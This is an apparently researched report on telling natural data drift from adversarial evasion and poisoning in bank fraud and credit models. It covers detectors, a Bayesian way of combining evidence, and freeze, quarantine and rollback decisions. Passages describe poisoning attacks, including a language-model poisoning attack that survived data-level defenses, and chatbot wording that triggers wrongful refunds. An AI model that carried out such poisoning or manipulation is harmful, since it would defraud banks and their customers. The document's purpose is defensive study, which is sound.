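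The filter's learning speed also affects how far an attacker can move the average. If the filter weighted all past payments equally and already had 1,000 of them, the same strategy would raise the average by only about $1.90 after 100 payments. But that filter would also take far longer to adapt if the account holder opened a more expensive shop.

Tests of individual payments miss the attack, but a test of the whole sequence may catch it. If payments fall above and below the average equally often, the probability of ten in a row above it is about one in 1,000. Comparing payments with the original $100 average would also reveal the change, just as comparing updates with the original model reveals approval creep. Neither test would prove an attack, since a shop that steadily raised its prices could produce the same record.

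### Adversarial drift

Adversarial drift is a change in the data that happens because someone learns how the deployed model behaves and adapts to it. The idea goes back to *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), a paper about malware. Baqazi's summary of the paper, a course presentation with the same title, defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade a classifier immediately or to make later evasion easier. The second kind of change includes some forms of poisoning.

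The researchers divided malware samples by date into two periods of 60,000 samples each and trained classifiers to recognize them. According to Baqazi, they concluded that tests of security models should follow the order in which samples appeared. If a tester mixes the periods at random, the model can train on an attacker's later methods and then be tested on earlier ones. A bank that mixes several years of fraud in its training and test data will likewise overestimate how well its filter handles fraudsters who adapt.

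Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish adversarial drift from other drift by three features: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the deployed model, and its purpose is to make that model fail. For example, a fraud ring may switch to domestic payments if a bank's filter is strict about foreign ones, or look for older accounts if it is strict about new payees. Families on holiday pay foreign hotels under either filter because they aren't trying to evade it.

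A change in the data that depends on the model is useful evidence of an attack, but it doesn't prove one. An applicant who learns that high card balances lower her score may pay them off. She changes her inputs because of the model, but she also becomes more likely to repay. A lender's refusals determine which borrowers appear in its data, even without an attack. Some attacks also don't depend on the model, since a thief may use a stolen card without knowing or caring what fraud filter the bank has.

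The first mark also fits evasion better than poisoning. When an attacker makes harmless payments to influence a model's next update, the bank records them as legitimate, so the legitimate cases in its data are the ones that appear to have changed.

Sethi and Kantardzic, crediting the 2013 paper, also warn that an attacker who learns too much about the legitimate cases may imitate them perfectly. Retraining on the same inputs then fails because nothing in them separates fraud from honest payments, and the bank has to find new inputs. They argue that a bank should try to prevent this even if the model becomes slightly easier to evade. The argument has some force for a bank that can detect and correct errors quickly, but less where one missed fraudulent payment can cost a million dollars.

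Later work considers attacks on how models adapt. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe how false data can imitate drift, making a system adapt to a change that never happened or slowing its response to a real one. They distinguish attacks that corrupt individual cases from those that create a whole false pattern. They also report that existing detectors could not tell real drift from adversarial drift, which is a serious problem for any bank that retrains automatically after an alarm. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, show that many common drift detectors have blind spots that an informed attacker could exploit.

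Even in malware research, where the idea began, few studies combine drift and attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the aging of malware detectors separately from deliberate evasion, and that most evasion tests assume the underlying data stay the same. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) examine attacks on a classifier and its drift detector together, and report that attacks designed for the classifier work differently against the detector. A bank therefore can't assume that its drift alarms will either miss or catch an attack that fools its fraud model. Malware differs from payments in many ways, so these studies are stronger evidence that banks need to test drift and attacks together than they are of how a bank's system would perform.

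### Real attacks and laboratory demonstrations

The clearest financial cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involve identity checks. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks or used deepfakes or other people's pictures to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past ID.me's face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attacks targeted benefit systems, but a bank that opens accounts remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document faces the same kind of deception.

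In another real case, researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Of 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods common in the research literature. The 2% share applies only to pages marked as uncertain, because the sample excluded any that had evaded the detector completely. Still, both cases suggest that a bank should test its systems against simple tricks as well as sophisticated attacks.

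Laboratory work covers a wider range of attacks. Researchers have evaded commercial malware detectors and an email-protection system, but Vassilev and colleagues classify these as demonstrations that did not lead to real attacks. They also cite research on evading financial models and on poisoning models that use financial and business records. Such studies show that an attack is possible if the attacker has the knowledge and control the researchers assumed, so a bank has to check whether those assumptions hold for its own system.

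None of the three real poisoning incidents in the March 2025 report involved a bank. The report describes poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training, which supports treating it as less common than evasion. But the report can't cover later incidents, and public records probably undercount attacks on banks, because a bank has little reason to announce that its fraud model was poisoned and may mistake the poisoning for natural drift.

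## Telling natural drift from an attack

A bank that detects a change in its data still has to find out why it happened. The model may need to learn from the new data if school holidays caused the change, but if a fraud ring caused it, learning from those data may help the ring. Statistical tests can show that a change is real and where in the data it lies, but they often cannot show who or what caused it.

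### Why a distribution test is not enough

A distribution test such as the population stability index (PSI) uses only the old data and the new data. Honest customers and an attacker can change those data in the same way, and the test then gives the same result for both. The bank therefore needs other evidence to identify the cause.

Suppose payments to foreign hotels rise from 2% of 10,000 weekly payments to 3%. PSI for this two-way split is 0.0042, about 20 times the average that chance alone would produce, so the change is almost certainly real. But PSI would be the same whether the 100 extra payments came from families on holiday or from thieves testing stolen cards. More weeks of the same data would give a more precise estimate of the increase but wouldn't show who made the extra payments.

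The first premise is true of any distribution test, but it depends on which data the bank includes. If the bank adds the age of each account and the phone that made each payment, families and thieves may no longer look alike. The argument therefore applies only to the data tested, and the bank can address it by collecting evidence that the first test left out.

The second premise is only that the two changes can match, and sometimes they don't. *USAD* (2026) presents a test that compares batches of images with a clean reference set. The natural shift was CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same ten categories as the model's training images. The attack was PGD, a standard method that alters pixels slightly to make a classifier fail. The test flagged every attacked batch and fewer than 10% of the naturally shifted ones, and its scores separated the two almost perfectly. PGD probably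 leaves a trace because ordinary photographs don't contain its calculated pixel changes, but a thief who books a real hotel room with a stolen card leaves no comparable trace in the payment record.

The same ambiguity can arise without an attacker. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening falls if subscribers listen less, in which case more of them will leave. It also falls if a database lookup fails and the software fills in zeros, although only the records have changed.

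The researchers tried two ways of estimating the model's current performance without outcomes. One assumes that the mix of subscribers has changed, and the other that the recording has. These were the average errors in the estimated F1 score, alongside the error from simply assuming that performance had stayed the same:

| What had changed | Assuming the same performance | Assuming different subscribers | Assuming faulty records |
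|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The lookup failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a theoretical limit on defending models that keep learning. They study methods that penalize each update for moving the parameters far from their previous values. Their attacker knows the current model and can alter the data in some updates. Suppose the attacker can shift the average of the data and can poison a fixed share of all updates, such as one night in ten, for as long as the model runs. Hu and Duan show that in some cases no penalty guarantees that the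 model will converge on the right answer. A penalty strict enough to keep out the attack would also keep out legitimate changes, because the two are statistically indistinguishable.

Hu and Duan also prove that a defense can work against some persistent attacks, namely those that poison only a limited number of updates in total, however strongly, or add only limited noise that averages to zero. Their defense for the first case compares the two latest updates, because a single large update could be either an attack on a good model or honest data correcting a model that earlier attacks had damaged.

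The second premise therefore holds best for an attacker who can imitate honest behavior in everything the bank records. A thief can rarely do this, because even a payment that matches an honest one in amount, time and type of merchant has to reach somebody who will pass the proceeds to him.

### Replay comes first

A bank should begin with the causes it can test directly, which are output variability and a version change.

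Suppose, as before, that a fraud system flagged 200 payments in one week and 260 in the next, and that it received an update in between. The bank runs both weeks' payments through both versions several times and averages the number of flags:

| | Old version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| First week's payments | 200 | 215 |
| Second week's payments | 240 | 260 |

If repeated runs on the same version differ by only three or four flags, output variability cannot explain an increase of 60. The version change adds 15 flags on the first week's payments and 20 on the second's. The new payments add 40 flags under the old version and 45 under the current one. Most of the increase therefore came from the new data, so the bank has reason to look for drift or an attack. If the current version had flagged 258 of the first week's payments, the bank should have investigated the update first.

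Replay can miss a fault in the software that prepares the model's inputs. In the streaming example, the stored inputs already contain the false zeros, so replaying them reproduces the fault. To catch it, a bank also needs to keep the raw records and rerun the preparation. Leest and colleagues also recommend recording whether each lookup found a match, which would reveal the failure directly.

In a continuously learning model, an attack can cause a version change. The bank can use replay to find the night the results changed, then go back to the previous night's version and repeat the update, leaving out one group of data at a time. If leaving out the payments from 40 new accounts restores the old results, those payments caused the change, though the account holders may not have intended it.

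### Customer groups and outside events

A natural cause usually has effects the bank can check. If school holidays explain the extra flags, the increase should be larger where schools have closed and should resemble last year's. A rise from 100 to 156 flags in a region on holiday, compared with 100 to 104 in a region where schools are open, would support the holiday explanation. Equal increases in both regions, with 45 of the 60 extra flags on accounts less than a month old, would count against it.

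The bank should write down which groups it expects to change before it looks at the results. A few groups will appear to have changed just by chance, and somebody who has already seen the results can usually think of a reason why. The size of the change matters too, because a holiday that added 20 flags last year does not easily explain an extra 60 this year.

These comparisons can raise false alarms and miss real attacks. When a university term begins, thousands of honest students may open accounts in one town and make similar payments. A fraud ring may wait for the holidays, or spread its payments across regions in the same proportions as the bank's customers. Figures from other banks can help, because a recession affects all of them, but a ring may attack several banks at once.

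### Signs of purpose

If natural causes leave part of the change unexplained, the bank can look for signs that somebody is trying to influence the model.

One sign of an attack is that applications cluster just on the approved side of the decision boundary. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. In a normal month, 100 applicants are just below the limit and 100 are just above it. If the numbers become 150 and 50, some applicants have probably learned where the limit is. But the lender's own loan calculator could have the same effect by suggesting the largest loan each person can get. A lack of clustering is only weak evidence that there is no attack, because an attacker who knows the limit can stay well away from it.

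A shift in payments just after a model update points more specifically to people responding to the model. If a bank lowers the payment size that triggers a check from $500 to $400, and a group of payments moves from $490 to $390 within days, a holiday is an unlikely explanation. But if a model updates every night, every change in the data follows an update, so timing alone is weak evidence. The bank could occasionally release an update to a random half of its accounts first. If payments move only in that half, the update caused the movement. The people responding may still be honest, since a customer whose $450 payment triggers a check may split the next one into two payments of $225 to save time.

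Shared devices or accounts suggest coordination, as when 300 loan applications come from 12 phones, but a broker, a branch tablet or a charity that helps refugees open accounts can produce the same pattern. Internet addresses are weaker evidence than devices because many customers on a mobile network or in an office can share one address. A check for shared devices will also miss a fraud ring that uses a separate phone for each application.

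Query patterns, such as the slightly altered retries described earlier, can reveal somebody probing the model. *D-ADD* (2025) offers some evidence that such patterns can distinguish deliberate probing from drift. Its detector scored batches of queries to image models for signs that somebody was trying to copy the model. With large enough batches, it separated all the malicious queries from the honest ones, even when the honest queries had shifted away from the training data, such as handwritten digits from a different collection.

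The need for large batches is a weakness because a ring of attackers can spread 1,000 queries over 200 accounts, leaving the bank only five from each unless it can link the accounts. Legitimate software can also look like an attack, for example when a shop's payment system retries automatically or a comparison site requests hundreds of similar loan quotes.

Of these signs, gain to identifiable parties comes closest to showing a motive. A bank might find, for example, that most of its chatbot's mistaken refunds went to nine accounts that opened in the same week and then sent the money to one another. Because almost every mistaken refund benefits someone, the bank has to check whether the recipients are connected and whether they acted as if they expected the error. The account holders may themselves be victims, because criminals trick people into receiving stolen money or pay them to do it.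 A saboteur, such as a rival who wants the model to fail, may gain nothing that appears in the bank's records.

### The exposed model and the hidden model

Attackers can learn only from the model that responds to them. Sethi and Kantardzic used this in 2018 to design a detector with a shadow model:

1. The software ranks the inputs by how well they separate honest from malicious cases, then deals them alternately into two sets.
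2. It trains the exposed model on one set and the hidden model on the other. Outsiders see only the exposed model's decisions.
3. It keeps a running average of how often the two models disagree. An attacker who has learned to fool the exposed model will probably fool the hidden one less often, so disagreement rises.
4. If the average moves more than three standard deviations from normal, the software asks people to label a few hundred new cases. If accuracy on those cases has fallen significantly, it retrains both models.

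For example, the models might normally disagree on 4% of cases, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so the alarm level is 7%. Each new case has a weight of 1/500 in the running average. If an attack raises disagreement to 30%, the average reaches the alarm level after about 60 cases.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing pages, and handwritten digits. Each stream had 20,000 cases, half of them malicious. The simulated attacker began probing after 1,000 cases and attacked after 10,000. It also discarded attack cases that seemed close to the decision boundary. These were the average accuracies over each stream:

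| Data | Never retrained | Every label available at once | Watching for uncertain cases | Exposed and hidden models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 96.5% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 92.9% |

The third method, MD3, is an earlier one by the same researchers that counts cases near the decision boundary. It missed all four attacks because the attacker stayed away from the boundary. The exposed and hidden models detected all four and needed labels for only 2.5% of cases. The last column shows results for the version that divides the inputs again each time it retrains.

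This was a good test of detecting attacks, but not of telling them from natural drift. The legitimate cases all came from the same fixed collection, so the attacker caused every change in the stream. In a bank, a holiday could change the amounts and merchants that the exposed model uses but not the devices that the hidden model uses, so the two models would disagree more even without an attack.

Fraud is also much rarer in a bank than in these streams. In a further test on the artificial data, the researchers reduced malicious cases to 5% and allowed only 25 labels after an alarm. The F1 score was 0.84 when they took about half of those labels from cases on which the models disagreed, and 0.66 when they chose cases at random. Disagreement can therefore help a bank decide which payments to investigate, even if it cannot establish the cause.

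The method also bases decisions on fewer inputs. In the researchers' tests on five security datasets, splitting the inputs in two lowered the weaker model's accuracy by 0.1 to 4.2 percentage points. A bank would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of earlier detection.

### A drift detector that resists poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk studied in 2020 how to keep a drift detector working when some of the data are false. Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them. It reconstructs new cases less accurately when they differ from those it has learned. The detector tracks this reconstruction error from batch to batch and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

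Two additions limit the effect of poisoning. The first reduces the influence of extreme cases on each update of the detector. The second models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that seem corrupted.

The researchers used 12 data streams of between one million and 9.6 million cases, half artificial and half real. The real streams covered subjects such as particle physics, sensors and network intrusions, but not finance. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of cases at random. In another they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 cases each. They compared their detector with five others by using each to trigger updates to a classifier and measuring the classifier's accuracy.

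They report that their detector performed best on every stream, but their robustness figures are hard to interpret. They define the measure as the share of performance lost to poisoning:

(performance on clean data − performance on poisoned data) / performance on clean data

A lower value should therefore be better, but the researchers treat higher values as better. On the first stream, with false labels, they give their detector 0.85 and the others 0.55 to 0.67. Taken literally, these figures mean that their detector lost the most performance. The figures may instead be the share of performance that each detector kept, but the researchers do not say so. They also report that with their detector, the classifier's accuracy did not fall sharply on any stream, even when 25% of labels were false. That supports the ranking but does not clarify what the robustness figures measure.

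The experiment also does not show whether the detector can recognize deliberate manipulation. The researchers chose the false labels at random and generated the false patterns with standard software, so no attacker adapted to the detector. They also assume that attacks usually make up a small part of the data. But the first 250 customers of a new product are also a small, unusual group, and a detector that treats such groups as corrupted could be slow to learn about them.

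### Later work

*Learn to Adapt* (2022) tested detectors by injecting false patterns and individual false cases into security data, and reported lower accuracy for models of web addresses and network traffic. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned data from internet-connected devices with false labels in some tests and noise in others. The number of alarms from a standard drift detector varied widely with the classifier, the kind of attack and the amount of poisoning. A bank therefore can't infer an attack from an unusual number of drift alarms alone.

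This work and Hu and Duan's theory do more to justify caution than to help banks tell drift from an attack. None of these experiments combined natural drift and an adaptive attacker in one stream of bank payments, which is the test a bank would most need.

### Combining the evidence

No sign of purpose is conclusive, so a bank has to combine several. Bayes' rule gives the method:

new odds of attack = old odds × (probability of the evidence under attack / probability of the evidence under natural drift)

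Suppose 2% of the unexplained changes that reach this stage are attacks, so the odds of an attack are 2 to 98. The bank then finds that many of the affected applications share devices. It has seen this in 60% of past attacks and 5% of natural changes, so device sharing is 12 times as likely in an attack as in a natural change. This raises the odds to 24 to 98, or a probability of about 20%.

The bank then finds that the loan money has gone to a few connected accounts, a pattern it has seen in 40% of attacks and 5% of natural changes. The pattern is therefore eight times as likely in an attack. If this evidence is independent of the first, the odds of an attack become 192 to 98, a probability of about 66%.

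Independence here means that, in both attacks and natural drift, the first sign does not make the second more or less likely. That could easily be false, because an honest broker might submit all his clients' applications from one tablet and also receive the loan money on their behalf. Suppose that 20% of natural changes with shared devices also have connected accounts, while the figure for attacks remains 40%. The second sign is then only twice as likely under attack, and the probability of an attack rises from 20% to 33% instead of 66%. If the two signs always occur together, the probability stays at 20%.

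Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If only 2% of natural changes with shared devices also had connected accounts, this second sign would be 20 times as likely under attack, and the probability of an attack would reach 83%. The bank therefore needs to know how often the signs occur together as well as how often each occurs.

Missing evidence also counts. If the bank looks for connected accounts and finds none, the ratio is 60% to 95%, assuming independence, and the probability of an attack falls from 20% to about 13%.

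The result depends on how accurate its inputs are. If the 60% came from six of ten past attacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%, and the final probability could be from 46% to 74% even if every other number were exact. With a starting probability of 0.5% instead of 2%, the same two signs would give only 33%. Banks will also tend to underestimate the starting probability, because they count unrecognized attacks as natural drift.

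### Fraudsters who adapt to a filter

Fraudsters who change their methods to get past a filter are attackers by definition, but they may act separately and leave no sign of coordination. Suppose a bank starts checking every payment above $500. Fraudulent payments above that amount fall from 100 a month to 20, while those below it rise from 50 to 110. Fraudsters may have switched to smaller payments, or a new telephone scam that involves small sums may have started in the same month. Other banks' figures would help to show which happened, because a new scam should also increase small frauds at banks that kept their old filters, while a switch to avoid this bank's filter should not.

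A model's inputs may show no sign of either natural drift or an attack. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested monitoring without outcome data on about 590,000 card transactions. The monitoring detected every artificial drift that changed the inputs, but none that changed only the relation between the inputs and fraud. Fraudsters can exploit this gap by making their transactions look like those of a legitimate customer.

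Banks that update their fraud models automatically already treat some of fraudsters' adaptation as ordinary drift. This makes sense when the new fraud labels are reliable, but not when fraudsters also influence them.

### Applicants who improve their scores

People also respond to models lawfully. Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects adapt to them. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters named it in a 2016 paper.

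Suppose a scorecard favors applicants with low card balances, and three people want better scores. One pays off $3,000 a month from her savings until her debts are gone. Another pays off his card with $3,000 borrowed from his brother, a loan that appears in no credit record. The third sends the lender a forged card statement. All three deliberately change an input to raise their scores, so defining an attack by intent alone would cover them all. That definition would be too broad, because the first applicant's data are true and she has become a better risk.

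The bank needs to check separately whether applicants lied, which documents and direct questions can show, and whether a low balance still indicates the same risk, which only repayments can show. Suppose 1,000 borrowers reduced their balances sharply before applying, and the scorecard gave each a 2% probability of default. If about 20 default, the reductions reflected real improvement. If 45 default, more than five standard deviations above the expected number, a low balance no longer indicates as low a risk for this group. The model itself would have caused this concept drift, which could happen even if no applicant lied.

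### A viral post

Suppose a popular post tells people to ask a bank's chatbot, "Can I get my overdraft fee back?", and 4,000 people send that exact question in one afternoon. The input drift is very large and the repeated queries resemble an attack, but they come from thousands of established accounts and devices, most people ask only once, and the post appeared before the surge. An attacker probing the chatbot would be more likely to change the wording after each answer.

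A question that spread through a post may still be an attack, because the post's author may have found wording that makes the chatbot pay refunds by mistake. If the question produces a wrongful $30 refund in 2% of conversations, the bank loses about $2,400 that afternoon. The author may have intended to manipulate the chatbot, while the customers who copied the question only wanted their money back. The bank can tell an attack from drift better by testing the exact wording against ordinary versions of the same question than by studying the 4,000 senders. If ordinary wording produces wrongful refunds just as often, the post has exposed a general fault in the chatbot, and the author may not have known about it.

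### An attack during a market shock

A real outside event and an attack can happen together. Suppose a currency falls sharply and customers rush to move money abroad, so foreign transfers rise from 500 a day to 2,000. A fraud ring sends 60 stolen sums abroad on the same day. If the bank can use past shocks to predict the day's total only to within 200 transfers, it can't detect 60 extra ones from the total.

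Finding a natural cause is not safe evidence against an attack here, although it often is elsewhere because the change no longer needs another explanation. An attacker may choose the day of the shock because unusual payments attract less attention then. The streaming experiment also shows how badly an analysis can perform when it attributes a change with several causes to only one.

The bank can check a measure that the shock should not affect. Suppose 1% of foreign transfers normally go to accounts less than a week old. The bank would expect 20 such transfers out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 80 would be far beyond chance. But frightened customers may also have opened accounts abroad that week to hold their own savings, so the bank would still have to find out who owns the receiving accounts.

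## Updating, freezing or rolling back while the cause is uncertain

A bank often has to decide whether its model should learn from new data before it knows whether an attacker has manipulated that data. Learning from it could teach the model what the attacker wants, but refusing to learn isn't a safe default. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a learner that treats all unfamiliar data as corrupted can't adapt to anything new.

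### The freeze-or-adapt rule

Suppose a fraud model retrains every night, and payments to new payees have changed in a way the bank can't explain. The bank can let the model keep learning or freeze it. If the change is an attack and the model learns from it, the bank loses an extra amount A. If the change is natural and the bank freezes the model, it loses an extra amount F through new frauds it misses and honest payments it blocks. Assume for now that the other two combinations cost nothing extra. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected costs are

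adapting: p × A

freezing: (1 − p) × F

Freezing is cheaper when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (A + F)

If A is $900,000 and F is $100,000, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example, shared devices raised the probability of an attack to about 20%. The expected cost is then $180,000 for adapting and $80,000 for freezing, so the bank should freeze the model even though the change is four times as likely to be natural as malicious.

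The assumption about the other two combinations is rarely quite true. Freezing stops the model from learning the attacker's data, but it doesn't stop payments that already get past the model. If the bank would lose $400,000 of the $900,000 either way, freezing saves only $500,000 and the threshold rises to 17%. F should also include the harm to customers whose payments the bank wrongly blocks, which doesn't appear in the bank's own losses. If that harm doubles F to $200,000, the original 10% threshold rises to 18%.

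The threshold depends only on the ratio of A to F, and a bank that has never found a poisoned model will largely be guessing A. If A could be anything from $300,000 to $2.7 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 3.6%. A bank that puts the chance of poisoning at 20% can't be sure that freezing is right, but it can if it puts the chance at 50%.

### Delay and a third option

The cost of staying frozen usually grows as the world moves further from the model's training data. If the future loss from staying frozen rises from $100,000 to $400,000, the threshold rises from 10% to 31%. A bank that rightly froze its model at a 20% probability of attack should then let it learn again, unless it has since found more evidence of an attack. Money already lost by freezing doesn't affect the decision. If the attack has also grown and A has quadrupled, the threshold stays at 10%.

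A short freeze can be worthwhile even below the threshold if the bank uses the time to investigate. Suppose the bank can identify the cause in three days, the investigation costs $5,000, and freezing the model for those three days costs $15,000 if the drift is natural. At a 5% probability of attack, following the rule above, the bank would adapt the model at an expected cost of $45,000. Freezing it for three days and then choosing correctly has an expected cost of about $19,000.

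The bank may also be able to update cautiously, for example by training only on data from long-standing customers. Suppose this costs $150,000 if there is an attack, because some poisoned data still get in, and $30,000 if the drift is natural, because the model learns more slowly. The expected costs are:

| Probability of attack | Adapt fully | Freeze | Update cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18,000 | $98,000 | $32,400 |
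| 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $42,000 |
| 20% | $180,000 | $80,000 | $54,000 |
| 50% | $450,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The cautious update is the cheapest choice between about 4% and 32%, which includes the 20% at which the simple rule said to freeze.

### Quarantine and honest outliers

A bank can update a model cautiously by keeping suspect records out of training while it investigates them and letting the model learn from the rest. Many drift detectors already set recent data aside, though for a different purpose. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how a warning signal makes the software store recent cases in a buffer and train a replacement model on them in the background, and how a stronger signal then puts the replacement into use. This speeds up adaptation, but an attacker who triggers both signals has supplied some of the replacement's training data. A bank can keep the buffer and require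 someone to look for the cause before the replacement takes over.

Quarantine works only if the bank can recognize the suspect records. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on language models' training data that survived 11 data-level defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They report that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker inserted the poison can't filter it out. Their attack concerns text, where a pattern can hide in wording that looks harmless, so it is weak evidence about tables of payments. But a bank that trains a language model on customers' conversations has good reason to test the trained model as well as the data.

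Quarantine also catches records from honest customers. Suppose 500 of 100,000 new records are poisoned, and the bank's filter quarantines 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. That makes 450 poisoned records and 995 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the quarantined records are honest.

Those 995 won't be a random sample of customers. They might include 600 of the 1,000 payments that recent immigrants sent to their families that week. The model would then learn about this group only from the 400 payments that look most like everybody else's, and would keep blocking payments like the other 600. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions wrongly flagged clean data as a complication but does not test it. The paper also cites earlier work in which making models less sensitive to small groups in the data could harm accuracy and fairness.

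The bank can limit this harm by still serving customers whose records are in quarantine, since it can keep a payment out of training without blocking it. It can also check a random sample of the quarantined records with the customers concerned. In the example, about 69 of every 100 would turn out to be honest, which would show that the filter is too broad. To stop temporary exclusions from becoming permanent, the bank can set a date by which it must either release a record or give a reason for keeping it in quarantine.

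### Limiting any one source

The bank may not need to know which records are suspect if it limits how much training data it takes from any one source. Suppose a nightly batch has 10,000 payments, and 20 accounts belonging to a fraud ring together made 2,000 of them (100 each), or 20%. If the bank trains the model on at most five payments per account, the ring's share falls to 100 of 8,100, or about 1.2%, provided no honest account exceeds the limit. The ring would need 400 accounts to get 2,000 payments into the training data again.

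Some honest accounts also exceed such limits. A wholesaler that makes 300 payments a day would count for only five, so the model would learn less about wholesalers. If the bank treats accounts that share a device as one source, the limit becomes harder to evade, but customers who applied through the same broker also have less influence on the model.

A related method reduces the influence of extreme records, whatever their source. Korycki and Krawczyk's detector does this, but they did not test it against an attacker who watches the model and adjusts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) models such an attacker, who has a probability ε of choosing each new record and can see everything the learner has done so far. A limit on each source keeps ε small, but a model that updates nightly gives the attacker a new version to study each day. *Online AutoML* reports that there is little research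 on protecting automated online learning from poisoning, so a bank should test such limits on its own system before relying on them.

### Testing an update on trusted data

Before accepting an update, the bank can test it on cases whose labels outsiders could not have influenced, such as payments that staff confirmed by phoning the customer. The bank would do this in addition to the routine approval tests, because an attacker may have mislabeled the newer cases in those.

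Overall accuracy on trusted data is not enough to judge an update. When Goel and colleagues were choosing settings for repairing a poisoned model, they found that the version with the highest overall accuracy could still make the errors the attacker wanted. They instead gave equal weight to overall accuracy and the share of known bad records on which the model had changed its answer. A bank that suspects payments to new payees should likewise check the update's results on those payments separately.

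Trusted data also go out of date. In the earlier mortgage example, an update that had learned about the higher risk of variable-rate loans would do worse than the old model on last year's confirmed loans, so the bank would reject it. The bank therefore needs recently confirmed cases. Confirming 500 cases by phone at $20 per call would cost $10,000. If few of those cases involve unusual customers, an update that treats such customers better will score only slightly higher on the test.

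### Human review and a simpler model

The bank can send the affected cases to staff and leave the rest to the model. If a change affects 300 payments a day and each takes ten minutes to review, review takes 50 staff hours a day, and honest customers wait for their money. A clerk with only 30 seconds per payment will probably approve most of what the model proposes. The National Law Review's summary of the OCC's framework notes that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight, and that reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action.

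An attacker can also fill the queue with false cases. Korycki and Krawczyk explain that software that chooses cases for people to label rates false patterns as new and informative. Reviewing these cases takes up the experts' time even if they recognize every one as false. The bank can protect some of that time by choosing part of the queue at random.

When the model is in doubt, the bank can temporarily replace it with an older or simpler one. A scorecard that relies on account age and credit-bureau records gives an attacker fewer inputs to manipulate. An older model can also help with natural drift, because a version from last December may suit this December's payments better than one from October. But a simpler model may block more honest payments. If it blocks 1.5% of them instead of the usual 0.5%, a bank that handles 100,000 honest payments a day would refuse 1,000 more each day. The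 attacker may also have learned to evade the older model when it was in use, or may provoke the switch because the simpler model is easier to fool.

Banks often plan fallbacks for outages, but a poisoned model keeps answering, so it won't set off an outage alarm. The OCC's framework also points to systems that remain operational while taking inappropriate actions, and the National Law Review suggests planning for incorrect operation as well as outages. To cover a poisoned model, the bank needs a trigger based on results, such as a rise in mistaken refunds, and it has to rehearse the switch to the fallback.

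### What rollback needs

If poisoning began on 3 March and the bank discovers it on 24 March, rolling back to the 2 March version removes the attacker's influence, but also everything the model learned from honest customers in those three weeks. Types of fraud that first appeared in mid-March will get through again until the bank retrains the model.

Stored versions give the bank something to return to, but it also needs data lineage, a record of where each training example came from and which model versions learned from it. If the bank traces the attack to 40 accounts, it can use lineage to find all their payments, the labels they influenced and anything computed from them. For example, poisoned payments may have lowered a merchant's average fraud rate, which the model uses as an input for every other customer of that merchant. A second model may also have learned from the first one's scores.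 Without lineage, the bank can't tell which March data are safe to use, so it has to discard all of them or risk poisoning the model again.

The attack may also have begun before anyone noticed it. If it began on 20 February, the version of 2 March is already poisoned. The bank should therefore test the restored version on the affected type of case before trusting it.

### Removing the influence of bad data

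Retraining from scratch without the bad records is the cleanest repair, but it depends on finding nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues added a small patch of white pixels and a false label to 500 of the 50,000 images in a standard training set, so that the trained model misjudged any image with the patch. They then retrained without some of the altered images, as if only those had been found. Removing up to 80% of them brought no improvement, as even the 100 that remained, 0.2% of the data, were enough to preserve the attack.

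When the attack swapped labels between two categories without adding a patch, however, retraining helped steadily as more of the false labels were identified. The 80% figure therefore applies to attacks with a trigger, and it comes from images. Even so, a bank that finds 30 of a ring's 40 accounts shouldn't assume it has solved three-quarters of the problem.

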